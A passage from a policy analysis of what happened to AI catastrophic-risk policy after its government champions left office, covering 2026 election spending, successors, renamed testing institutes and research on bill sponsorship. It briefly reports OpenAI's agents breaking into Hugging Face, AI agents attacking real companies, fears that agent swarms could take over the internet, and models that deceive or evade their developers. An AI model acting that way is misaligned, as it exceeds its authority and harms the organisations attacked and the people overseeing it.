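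The side favoring regulation spent more on these races. Gage attributes $44.4 million to it and $27.9 million to Leading the Future's side. This seems to contradict Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), which reported in July that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising. The two differ partly because Leading the Future held money back. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, as Stan reports. It also spent on state races, such as Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, which federal totals leave out.

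Much of the safety side's money was in a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed Bores. Comparing only the super PACs' fundraising therefore omits money still in the nonprofit, but adding the nonprofit's total to theirs counts the transferred money twice.

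### Whether the money decided anything

Both networks had excellent records in the primaries. According to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, with two still to face voters, and Public First Action had won every race but Bores's. These records mean little, because a group can support candidates who were going to win anyway. White demonstrates this with Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

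The general election was a harder test for Leading the Future. According to Gage, it lost all three competitive races it entered on the Republican side: Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network's winning candidates mostly held safe seats.

All four Democrats whom Gage names as Public First's candidates won: Wiener, Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. This split suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered much more than Public First's money or message. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Public First's Republican.

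Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, set out to defeat ten politicians they saw as friendly to the AI industry, and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Los Angeles Democrat, so a Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat. His loss is the best evidence, though only a single case, that campaigning against AI money can hurt a targeted candidate.

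### How far AI moved votes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites Associated Press figures that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. They also took more than 40 House seats, according to CBS figures that Gage cites.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that voters could name several factors, and that more of them cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The question also combined two largely unrelated subjects. Someone who objects to a data center may be worried about electricity bills, and may never have thought about whether AI could help a terrorist make a virus.

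Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which suggests that data centers were the stronger motive. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI does not seem to have decided how people voted, except in those measures and some local races. Hashim is more convincing on Congress as a whole, because voters reported many other grievances.

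Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters backed guardrails in the election and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to provide them. She has a bill to promote, but treating the election as a mandate may help to make it one. Members of Congress who believe that voters care about AI will spend more time on it, whether or not they are right.

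### New champions and the next Congress

Winning with money from a pro-regulation group does not by itself make a candidate a champion of catastrophic-risk policy. Of the winners Public First supported, only Wiener has written a state law on catastrophic risk, and he did so before the group spent anything on him. Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks have not yet voted in Congress. They may become champions, but the money shows only that donors expect them to be helpful. Ricketts already votes in the Senate, but a donor's support is not evidence of how he has voted.

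The election may do more for champions already in Congress. Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing advanced models in 2023, will be back in the majority and better placed to get hearings and votes. Ted Lieu sits on the panel that House Democrats set up to prepare AI policies for a majority, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

Hashim expects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Hashim reasons that large majorities reduce the need to compromise, and that members now have less to fear from Leading the Future's money.

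This is probably too optimistic about the timing. Democrats had not agreed on a plan before the election. In June, Roll Call described a party torn between bipartisan compromise and sweeping rules of its own. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October members had put forward a range of rival proposals. A larger majority brings in more kinds of Democrats, and Irwin and colleagues expect pressure for results to divide them further. Some Republican help is available. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

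Senate Democrats will need Republican votes to pass AI legislation. They and their independent allies held 47 seats before the election, so seven gains would bring them to 54, and on the morning after the vote Hashim thought they might reach 56. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so they would need four to six Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes, or 11 to 13 Republicans, along with two-thirds of the House. Trump has called fears of catastrophic AI risk a hoax, and getting a bill past him is one of Wiener's worries. Wiener describes himself as "cautiously optimistic" that Congress can rein in AI.

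## What it means for a successor to inherit the issue

When a champion leaves, four things can pass to someone else: the post, the institution, the legal duty and the cause. The post is the job, such as technology secretary or senator for Utah. The institution is the organization that does the work, with its staff and budget. The legal duty is what the law requires of companies and officials, whoever holds office. The cause is a willingness to use power to prevent an AI catastrophe. A successor who has not taken on the cause is unlikely to start anything new, even though filling the vacancy looks like continuity.

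### Passing on one thing without the others

John Curtis inherited only Romney's Senate seat, because Romney left behind no institution or law on AI risk. In Britain, Burnham abolished the job of technology secretary, but UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and kept working. Dunlop notes that most of the technology department's other functions went back to where they had been before Sunak created it.

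On his first day, Trump ended developers' legal duty to report but left the testing institute open. The EU's legal duty on developers took effect on schedule, although most of the people who had written it were gone. SB 53 will likewise still bind developers while Wiener's seat in the California Senate is empty.

An official in a different office can also take up the issue. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the Commerce Department's testing center publish its findings, a request no commerce secretary had made in public.

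### Tests for inheriting the cause

A successor who inherits the issue names catastrophic harm as the reason for acting, uses the office's powers or money to prevent it, gives something up to do so, and acts without outside pressure. These tests are stricter in some ways than the ones for a champion because a successor starts with more already in place, such as the testing institute that Sunak had to create and Kyle only had to leave alone.

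Acting on AI catastrophic risk might mean quarreling with colleagues, using a place in a crowded legislative program, or angering a foreign government. Kyle acknowledged the danger and promised a law, but the government delayed the bill when it threatened to cause trouble with Washington. Officials who act only when they expect no such difficulties will probably stop when one arises.

The test of outside pressure is the hardest to apply. A strict version would exclude nearly everyone, including Sunak, who acted after ChatGPT had alarmed the public and company heads had warned of extinction. A more workable test is whether the official began before an incident forced the issue, or did more than the incident required. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, most governments with any interest in AI had to respond. A response made in those months is weak evidence of what the same official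 will do in a quiet year, so it is fairer to wait before judging.

### When the work continues under another name

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their testing bodies in 2025. Critics and supporters disagreed about what else changed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the American center as a continuation of the institute's "core mission", MacKenzie reported. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center would still evaluate safety but would also support the administration's light-touch approach to regulation.

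In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be giving up on addressing bias and discrimination, which are separate from catastrophic risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the more relevant objection that scrutiny "under the banner of security" could be superficial and clear AI systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with AI companies.

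The dangers a body studies matter more than its name. The word "security" suggests an attacker, which fits work on biological weapons and hacking. It fits loss of control less well, because a model can escape its developer's control without any outsider's help. A renamed body has kept the whole subject only if it still studies models that deceive or evade the people running them. Both bodies did some of this work after 2025. The American center also kept assessing new models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, according to NIST.

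A minister may avoid the word "safety" to protect the work from hostile colleagues, so it would be unfair to conclude from vocabulary alone that the minister has dropped the issue. Funding research into loss of control should count for more than word choice. But an official who lets inherited work continue, and justifies it only in terms of innovation or national leadership, has not taken up the issue, even though the institution remains.

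### The verdicts so far

| Champion | Successor | Inherited the cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Starmer and his technology secretaries | No | They kept UK AISI but would not bear the cost of a bill |
| Sunak | Burnham | Too early | He has named the danger and funded work on it, but only after serious incidents, and has put off a law |
| Biden's team | Trump and Lutnick | No | Testing continued, but neither has consistently named mass harm or accepted a cost to prevent it |
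| Romney | Curtis | No | He has led no proposal on catastrophic risk |
| Tudorache | McNamara in Parliament, Virkkunen in the Commission | Too early | He monitors the rules and she has begun to enforce them, but neither has yet paid a price |
| Wiener | None yet | Too early | California has not filled his seat |
| Bores | The next Assembly member | Too early | The term begins in January 2027 |

No successor in the table clearly inherited the issue. The table leaves out Hawley and Blumenthal because they proposed licensing before Romney's framework existed and were continuing their own work when they returned to the subject. It leaves out Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act alongside Bores, for the same reason. An issue can survive an official's departure because other champions remain, even if nobody inherits it.

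### Bills that lose their sponsor

The closest research to Romney's case is about which failed bills come back. In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) drew a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–1990. They counted identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, even when members introduced them in different Congresses. Most of the proposals stayed on the agenda only briefly. By that standard, the disappearance of Romney's bill was not unusual, and the bill might have disappeared even if he had stayed.

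*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) used text matching to find bills that members reintroduced between 2003 and 2023. Members were more likely to reintroduce a bill that had many cosponsors, especially if the support came early or from the committee handling the bill. Public and media attention also seemed to make reintroduction more likely. An earlier version of the paper, *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), covered 2003 to 2019 and found that members gave particular weight to cosponsors from their own party.

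Only four colleagues supported Romney's bill early on, and Jerry Moran was the only Republican among them. He also sat on the relevant committee, so the bill depended on him. The comparison with these papers is loose, because they study the House and explain why members reintroduce bills, not what happens when a sponsor retires.

*The Legislative Recycling Bin*, a study of House bills from 1979 to 2015, found that a substantial amount of legislation had been introduced before or would be introduced again, and that these recycled bills were less likely to succeed. This doesn't mean that reintroduction harms a bill, since bills come back because they failed, and many failed because they had strong opponents. The study also follows the Health Equity and Accountability Act, which belongs to the Congressional Tri-Caucus, an alliance of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses. The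 caucuses had reasons to keep introducing the bill besides hoping it would pass. A caucus also continues after individual members leave, so the bill always has someone responsible for it.

Outside groups can play this part in state politics. In California an organization can write a bill, find a legislator to carry it, and be listed as its sponsor in the official analysis. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) examined the state's bills from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of those introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had outside sponsors. Those shares mean that a bill with an outside sponsor was more than twice as likely to become law as one without. The link held when the study compared bills that were similar in several other ways, though groups may still have been good at choosing bills that were already likely to pass.

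This is encouraging for SB 53, because a group that wants to add outside audits could draft the amendment and take it to any member of the legislature. Legislators rely less on bills drafted by outside groups as they gain experience, so newcomers may be the easiest to recruit. But technology companies can use the same method to weaken the law, and they have more money to spend on it. Each chamber has its own rules for bills still pending when a member leaves, which *What Happens to Bills Authored by a Former Member* (Micheli, 2022) explains.

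### Policies that lose their minister

The most detailed evidence on ministers comes from development aid. *Ministerial Turnover and Performance of World Bank Education Projects* (Bedasso, 2023) covers projects that ran between 2000 and 2017 in 114 countries. The main analysis included 407 education projects and took account of their length, design and supervision, as well as changes of national leader. When the number of education ministers was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a "satisfactory" rating was 11 points lower.

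Among 392 health projects, Bedasso found no significant link between ministerial turnover and project success. One possible reason is that health ministers more often have technical expertise and so differ less from one another, but the paper does not test this. In education, a project's chances of success fell only slightly with turnover when World Bank staff supervised it well. In case studies of 23 projects, the damage seemed to come from delays during the handover and from new ministers replacing senior managers.

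The paper also bears on Burnham's decision to break up DSIT. Projects were 12 points less likely to succeed when the number of ministries responsible for education was one standard deviation higher, but splitting the portfolio partway through a project was not significantly associated with the result. If the same holds in Whitehall, the fact that several departments now share the subject will be a more lasting problem than the upheaval of the move.

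All of this is correlation, as Bedasso acknowledges. A government in trouble may change ministers often and also run its projects badly.

Research on Portugal offers a closer parallel to Labour's broken promise. Conceição Belchior and Silveira (2023) studied election pledges and ministerial turnover between 1995 and 2019, and interviewed former ministers. They found that governments kept fewer pledges where ministers changed more often. The effect was strongest among junior ministers and in the most important ministries.

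British ministers rarely stay long in one post. The Institute for Government's *Government reshuffles*, written when Boris Johnson was prime minister, counted six work and pensions secretaries in four years, during a major reform of welfare payments. It argued that secretaries of state should expect to stay for at least three years. Both of Labour's technology secretaries served less than 18 months.

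How far this applies to AI depends on what a new minister inherits. A World Bank project comes with a loan agreement, written objectives and an outside supervisor. UK AISI similarly had a budget, a research program and specialists who knew what to do next, and it continued through each change of minister. The AI bill had a manifesto promise and a draft, but no supervisor who could withhold money if ministers missed a target date, as Kyle did three times before he was replaced.

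### What carries an issue across a departure

A statute is the strongest protection for duties that already exist. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes research with Nate Birkhead that classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Of five types of bill, repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Backers of a new law can trade favors until they have a majority, while a repeal offers only a choice between keeping the law and going back to what came before. Repeals are most likely in a law's first ten years and become much rarer after that. If Congress passed a frontier AI law in 2027, it would be most vulnerable to repeal until 2037.

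Ragusa argues that old laws survive partly because the people who benefit from them organize to defend them, as pensioners do with Social Security. But a law against AI catastrophe spreads its benefits across the whole population and puts its costs on a few rich companies, so its opponents are better organized than its beneficiaries. Laws that require outside audits, as Illinois's does, partly correct this by creating firms that make money from the rules. Those firms would have a financial reason to defend the law, but they might also defend pointless paperwork.

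Preemption is also easier than ordinary repeal because it leaves room to bargain. A senator who wants to displace SB 53 can offer federal safety rules in exchange.

A budget line protects an institution more weakly, because legislators can cut it without debating the policy. Ragusa lists defunding among the ways to undo a law without repealing it. The American testing center has depended on a small appropriation and the goodwill of the commerce secretary. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have addressed the dependence on goodwill by requiring the secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. A later secretary could not lawfully close a center that Congress had ordered, but could still neglect it.

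Career staff know which tests worked and which companies were difficult, and they can warn a new minister who has never thought about the subject, as UK AISI's directors warned Burnham. A new minister who replaces senior managers, as some did in Bedasso's case studies, can lose that knowledge. A departing champion may therefore do more by getting a respected civil servant into a senior job than by giving another speech.

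Having cosponsors in both parties reduces the risk that one election removes all of a bill's supporters. But research on reintroduction suggests that support from the sponsor's own party matters more when members decide whether to bring a bill back. A retiring senator should therefore look first for someone in the same party to take over the issue, preferably a member of the relevant committee, and keep allies in the other party in case it wins the majority.

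Outside groups are the only carriers on this list that no election or minister can remove directly. They can brief each new official and supply ready-made bills. The Institute for Government (2026) includes continuous championing among its lessons for ministers because it builds support among MPs, the public and the wider sector. Campaigners can continue that work after a minister leaves, but they still need someone in office to use the government's powers. They also depend on donors, and some of the money behind American campaigns for AI regulation comes from Anthropic, one of the companies that new laws would regulate.

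### Where the champions went

Anthropic has also hired several people from the governments that first took up AI safety. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Liam Booth-Smith, his former Downing Street chief of staff, applied to join Anthropic's external affairs team. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted jobs taken by former ministers and senior officials, published its advice on the move in June 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to her profile at Concordia, a nonprofit that holds summits for political and business leaders. Booth-Smith and Kelly are not among the nineteen champions, but both had worked closely with people who are.

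One argument for such moves is that they keep expertise in the field. Few people have run a testing institute or persuaded rival powers to discuss AI risk, and a developer's own decisions affect safety more directly than most government reports do. A former official who understands why states worry about a model might persuade a company to delay it. People also move from industry into government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before leading safety work at the American institute. Governments would struggle to recruit testers if they refused anyone with industry experience.

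The argument is weaker for the jobs that Sunak and Kelly took. In the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, Sunak described his role as advising senior leaders on economic and geopolitical trends, like an internal think tank. He said he was suited to it more because of his background in finance and technology and his grasp of those trends than because of his time in office. Kelly's title suggests that she works on spreading useful applications of AI. Both may influence how the company thinks about catastrophe, but neither job is mainly about preventing one.

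The committee found no sign that Sunak had made decisions in office in the hope of a job. He had met Anthropic only in groups, including the meeting with company heads in May 2023, and he said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. The committee worried more about the future, because Anthropic had a large interest in how Britain regulated AI and people could reasonably suspect that a former prime minister would give it unfair access.

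Microsoft had wider interests. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job cites an agreement between the company and the government covering about £9 billion of spending over five years. Microsoft had announced a £2.5 billion investment in Britain while Sunak was prime minister, and it was the largest investor in OpenAI.

Donating the pay removes Sunak's financial motive but not the companies' advantage. The committee therefore barred him from lobbying the government for either company, advising them on government contracts, or contacting officials on their behalf. Both companies agreed to keep him away from such work.

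Kelly's move raises a different concern: evaluators who expect to work for a developer one day have a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if most never act on it. Her institute had negotiated access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and she later joined Anthropic. The agreements were hardly a favor to Anthropic, and she left government after the administration changed.

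On balance, the expertise argument justifies letting officials move, but it does not make up for what the government loses. An adviser at one company helps that company, while a public tester can compare all the companies and tell ministers what those companies would prefer to keep quiet. When several former officials join the same developer, opponents can also more easily dismiss safety policy as that developer's business strategy. Press reports say Collin Burns lost the top job at the American testing center because he had come from Anthropic.

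Restrictions on former ministers are usually time-limited as a compromise. Sunak's lasted two years from his last day as a minister and expired in July 2026, the month Burnham took office and brought AI policy into the center of government. A separate parliamentary ban on paid lobbying still applies to Sunak while he remains an MP.

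## Whether the departures caused policy to weaken

The argument that the departures weakened policy on AI catastrophic risk has four premises:

1. Few people carried the issue.
2. Most of them left.
3. Their successors did not take it up.
4. Policy would have been stronger if they had stayed.

The record broadly supports the first three. Two heads of government, Biden and Sunak, led half of the main acts, both had left office by late January 2025, and no successor has clearly taken up the cause. However, twelve of the nineteen champions still held their posts. Policy might also have weakened just as much if everyone had stayed, so the conclusion depends on what Biden, Sunak and the others would have done with more time.

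The change of party in the White House ended developers' reporting duties, and Biden's own departure made little difference. Trump removed the duties on his first day. Biden would have kept them, but he had withdrawn from the race and would have left office that day whoever won. If Kamala Harris had won, the duties would probably have survived, because she had helped to present the policy and her party had no plan to repeal it. A statute might have protected them even after the Democrats lost.

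Sunak opposed an early AI law, so if the Conservatives had won in July 2024, Britain would probably still have had UK AISI and no AI bill, as it did under Labour. He might have given the subject higher priority. Within two months of the election, Labour canceled £1.3 billion of planned AI investment and dismissed Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of UK AISI, from his post as a senior policy adviser, according to *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. AEI took this as a sign that Britain was giving up its lead on safety. But £800 million of that was for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, intended for research of all kinds. Ministers complained that the Conservatives had never funded it, and Labour revived the project in June 2025. Rajkumar's dismissal is better evidence of a change in priorities, although UK AISI continued without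 him.

### The Paris summit

The change of mood became public at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in the series that Sunak had begun. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called it the AI Action Summit, invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and used it to announce more than €109 billion of investment in French AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with unequal access, jobs and energy use. Safety had almost disappeared from the official texts, though researchers discussed loss of control at side events.

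China signed the Paris AI summit declaration, but the United States and Britain did not (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

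Britain had almost the opposite complaint. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", as quoted in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. A government source also denied that Britain was trying to please Washington. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, instead attributed the refusal to alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

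The government probably had both motives. It was also delaying its AI bill because it feared a backlash from Trump, which makes the denial hard to believe. But its objection to the text was fair. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that worries about extinction, urged countries not to sign because the declaration was so vague, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. The declaration said little about catastrophic risk, so refusing to sign it did not weaken policy on that risk.

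The content of the Paris summit is better evidence that policy weakened, but the departures explain little of it. Macron had been president since 2017, and Sunak's government had announced at Bletchley that France would host. Ursula von der Leyen, a champion still in office, had quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament seventeen months before the summit. In Paris, speaking after Vance, she talked about Europe's chance to lead and promised €50 billion of public money to bring a planned investment program to €200 billion.

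Ministers took "safety" out of UK AISI's name that week even though Ian Hogarth, another champion who had stayed, was still its chair. He said its focus "from the start has been on security" (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). That was largely true, and he may have thought the new name would protect the work.

### Other explanations for 2025

Party ideology explains the weakening of policy in Washington well. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before Trump took office, and their allies welcomed the new tone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for breaking with earlier summits that it found "pessimistic and foreboding". But ideology predicts the wrong result in Britain, where voters replaced a party that opposed an early AI law with one that had promised it.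 Ideology also explains the positions of Republican leaders better than those of their voters. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported a May 2026 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. People often agree with this kind of question without caring much about the issue, but majorities that large are difficult to dismiss.

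Competition with China was the reason American officials gave most often, and it became more pressing when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones three weeks before the Paris summit. But Biden had worried about China too, and he restricted exports of advanced chips while making American developers report their tests. China is also more regulated than Trump suggested when he told CBS that it had no such restrictions. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment, mainly to control political content. Rivalry with China is compatible with more testing or less, so it alone cannot explain why policy weakened in 2025.

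The search for economic growth fits more of the cases than turnover does. Starmer wanted AI to raise productivity in a stagnant economy, Macron wanted investment, and von der Leyen wanted European companies to catch up. The three belonged to different parties, and only Starmer was new to his job. Trump had a similar motive. By 2026, spending on data centers and chips accounted for a large share of American economic growth, and he warned critics not to "kill the Golden Goose", according to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

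Business groups reinforced this. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce that March, praised Vance for no longer treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The clearest record of lobbying is from 21 May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an order letting companies voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Executives were already traveling to the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called to object. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would amount to licensing and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump called off the signing. In *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026), a source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers" wanted the order.

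The industry was divided, though. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. The objectors succeeded partly because they had allies in the administration. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that they appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vance's office who already favored faster development.

Finally, many officials in 2025 doubted the danger. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, no AI system had caused a catastrophe or come close to causing one, and people who had expected quick proof found the warnings of 2023 exaggerated. Officials with such doubts could treat safety work as less urgent than jobs or housing without opposing it. Several governments began to act after AI agents attacked real companies in 2026, which suggests that lack of evidence had held them back.

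Of these explanations, growth explains weaker policy in the most countries, while ideology explains why the United States went further than the others. Doubts about the risk made it easy for all of them to set safety aside. The champions' departures caused none of these pressures, although a determined minister might have resisted some of them.

### Canada, Australia and a comparison of cases

Canada's AI bill died while the minister responsible for it, innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne, was still in his job. The government had introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, and Champagne later proposed changes to cover general-purpose models. A Commons committee was still reviewing it on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and had Parliament suspended, which ended all unfinished government bills. Champagne moved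 to the finance ministry in March. In May the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he wanted to put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

Australia comes closer to a fair test, because the minister left while the prime minister and the governing party stayed. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and the most advanced general-purpose models, including testing and human oversight. Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, but Husic lost his place in the ministry because his New South Wales faction had to give one up. Tim Ayres replaced him. In December the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails, though it also decided to set up a safety institute.

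Husic was removed for reasons unrelated to AI, and within seven months the government had dropped the guardrails he had proposed. This is the best single piece of evidence that departures weaken policy, but it is not conclusive. Husic had been minister for almost three years without introducing a bill, and in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the guardrails. He might have lost the argument in Cabinet even if he had stayed.

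Canada and Australia both signed the Paris declaration, as SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) noted. Canada's bill had died the month before, and Australia dropped its guardrails ten months later, so signing the declaration was a poor predictor of domestic policy.

The table sorts nine cases by what happened up to the end of 2025. It includes Champagne, Husic and Peter Kyle, who are not on the list of champions but were each responsible for proposed rules that would have bound developers of advanced AI.

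| | Policy weakened | Policy held or advanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion or minister left** | US reporting duties (Biden); Senate extreme-risk bill (Romney); Australia's guardrails (Husic) | UK AISI (Sunak and Donelan); EU rules for frontier models (Tudorache) |
| **Champion or minister stayed** | Canada's AI bill (Champagne); Britain's AI bill (Kyle); Senate licensing plan (Blumenthal and Hawley) | California's SB 53 (Wiener) |

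Policy weakened in three of the five cases where the official left and in three of the four where the official stayed. If departures were the main cause, policy should have weakened more often where the official left. But there are only nine cases, and reclassifying one can change the comparison. Britain's bill is counted here as a case where the official stayed. Kyle was in office for every missed deadline, but he had moved to another department by the time ministers all but ruled out a bill. If Britain is counted as a departure instead, policy weakened in two-thirds of the cases in both groups.

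A policy's legal form is a better guide to whether it weakened than the departure of its champion. The two policies that outlasted their creators were a working institute and a law already passed. Of the six that weakened, five were proposals and one was an order that a president could revoke. Of the six proposals in the table, the two that lost their sponsor failed, and only one of the four that kept theirs, SB 53, became law. Keeping a sponsor seems to improve a proposal's chances, though they usually remain poor.

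Few governments had any policy on AI catastrophic risk to weaken, so there are too few cases to settle the question. Sunak and Biden were the most powerful officials to leave, and another party took over the government each time, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the person from the effect of losing the party. Nobody can observe what UK policy would have been in 2025 if Sunak had still been prime minister.

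### What changed Trump's position

Trump was president throughout 2026, so that year is a chance to see how much policy can change under the same president.

Policy first shifted because of Anthropic's Mythos model. The company had limited the model's release because of its hacking abilities, and officials drafted the May order in response. Twelve days after calling off the ceremony, Trump signed a revised version in private. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before their release. Trump signed it more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have started the change.

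The break-in did not change Trump's mind either. Two months later, on 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and asked for government help with international coordination. On 13 September Trump warned against a slowdown but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also dismissed the risks as a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

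Later that month he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

He softened again after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections on 3 November. In a CBS interview aired five days later, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that would leave the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he had in mind.

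On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he rejected in that speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses the word "robust" in its headline. The difference matters because a president who opposes only global rules could still sign an American law.

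The timing suggests that the election influenced Trump's language more than the break-in did. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so he has a reason to sound willing to negotiate. He was also responding to voters who mostly objected to data centers and worried about jobs and their children's education, rather than about catastrophe. His position on 8 November was close to his position on 13 September, so "shift" may be too strong a word. By early December he had not followed his remarks with a binding rule.

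The incidents had more effect on other politicians. Within five months of the break-in, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had proposed a kill switch, Thune and Cruz were negotiating over a power to block unsafe models, the EU's AI Office had sent formal demands for information, and Burnham had called for an international agreement on human control. None of this required anyone who had left to return. Thune, Cruz and Burnham had never championed the issue, which supports the view that events matter more than individuals.

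However, governments could act on those events only with the tools they already had. OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under a law that Tudorache had helped write, and Burnham learned about the pace of AI development from an institute that Sunak had founded. American senators could take up Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, but nobody had reintroduced Romney's bill, which would have let the government forbid a release.

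### Work that needed a particular person

Governments responded differently to the same events, which suggests that individual leaders had some influence. Every large democracy faced the release of ChatGPT and, in May 2023, the same warnings from company heads. Japan used its presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to agree on a voluntary code for developers, but only Britain, under Sunak, had a state team testing frontier models by that autumn. Ten other countries have since founded similar institutes, so Britain might have had one by 2025 under any prime minister. But it would have been younger and probably weaker when Mythos appeared, and other countries would have had no example to copy.

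The EU also nearly weakened its rules for frontier models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the most general AI models with self-regulation through codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators, including Tudorache and Benifei, refused, and the December deal kept the duties. Tudorache's influence on this outcome is less certain than Sunak's on the founding of UK AISI. Parliament had voted for such duties in June, so another rapporteur would have had the same instructions, though perhaps less determination to hold out for them.

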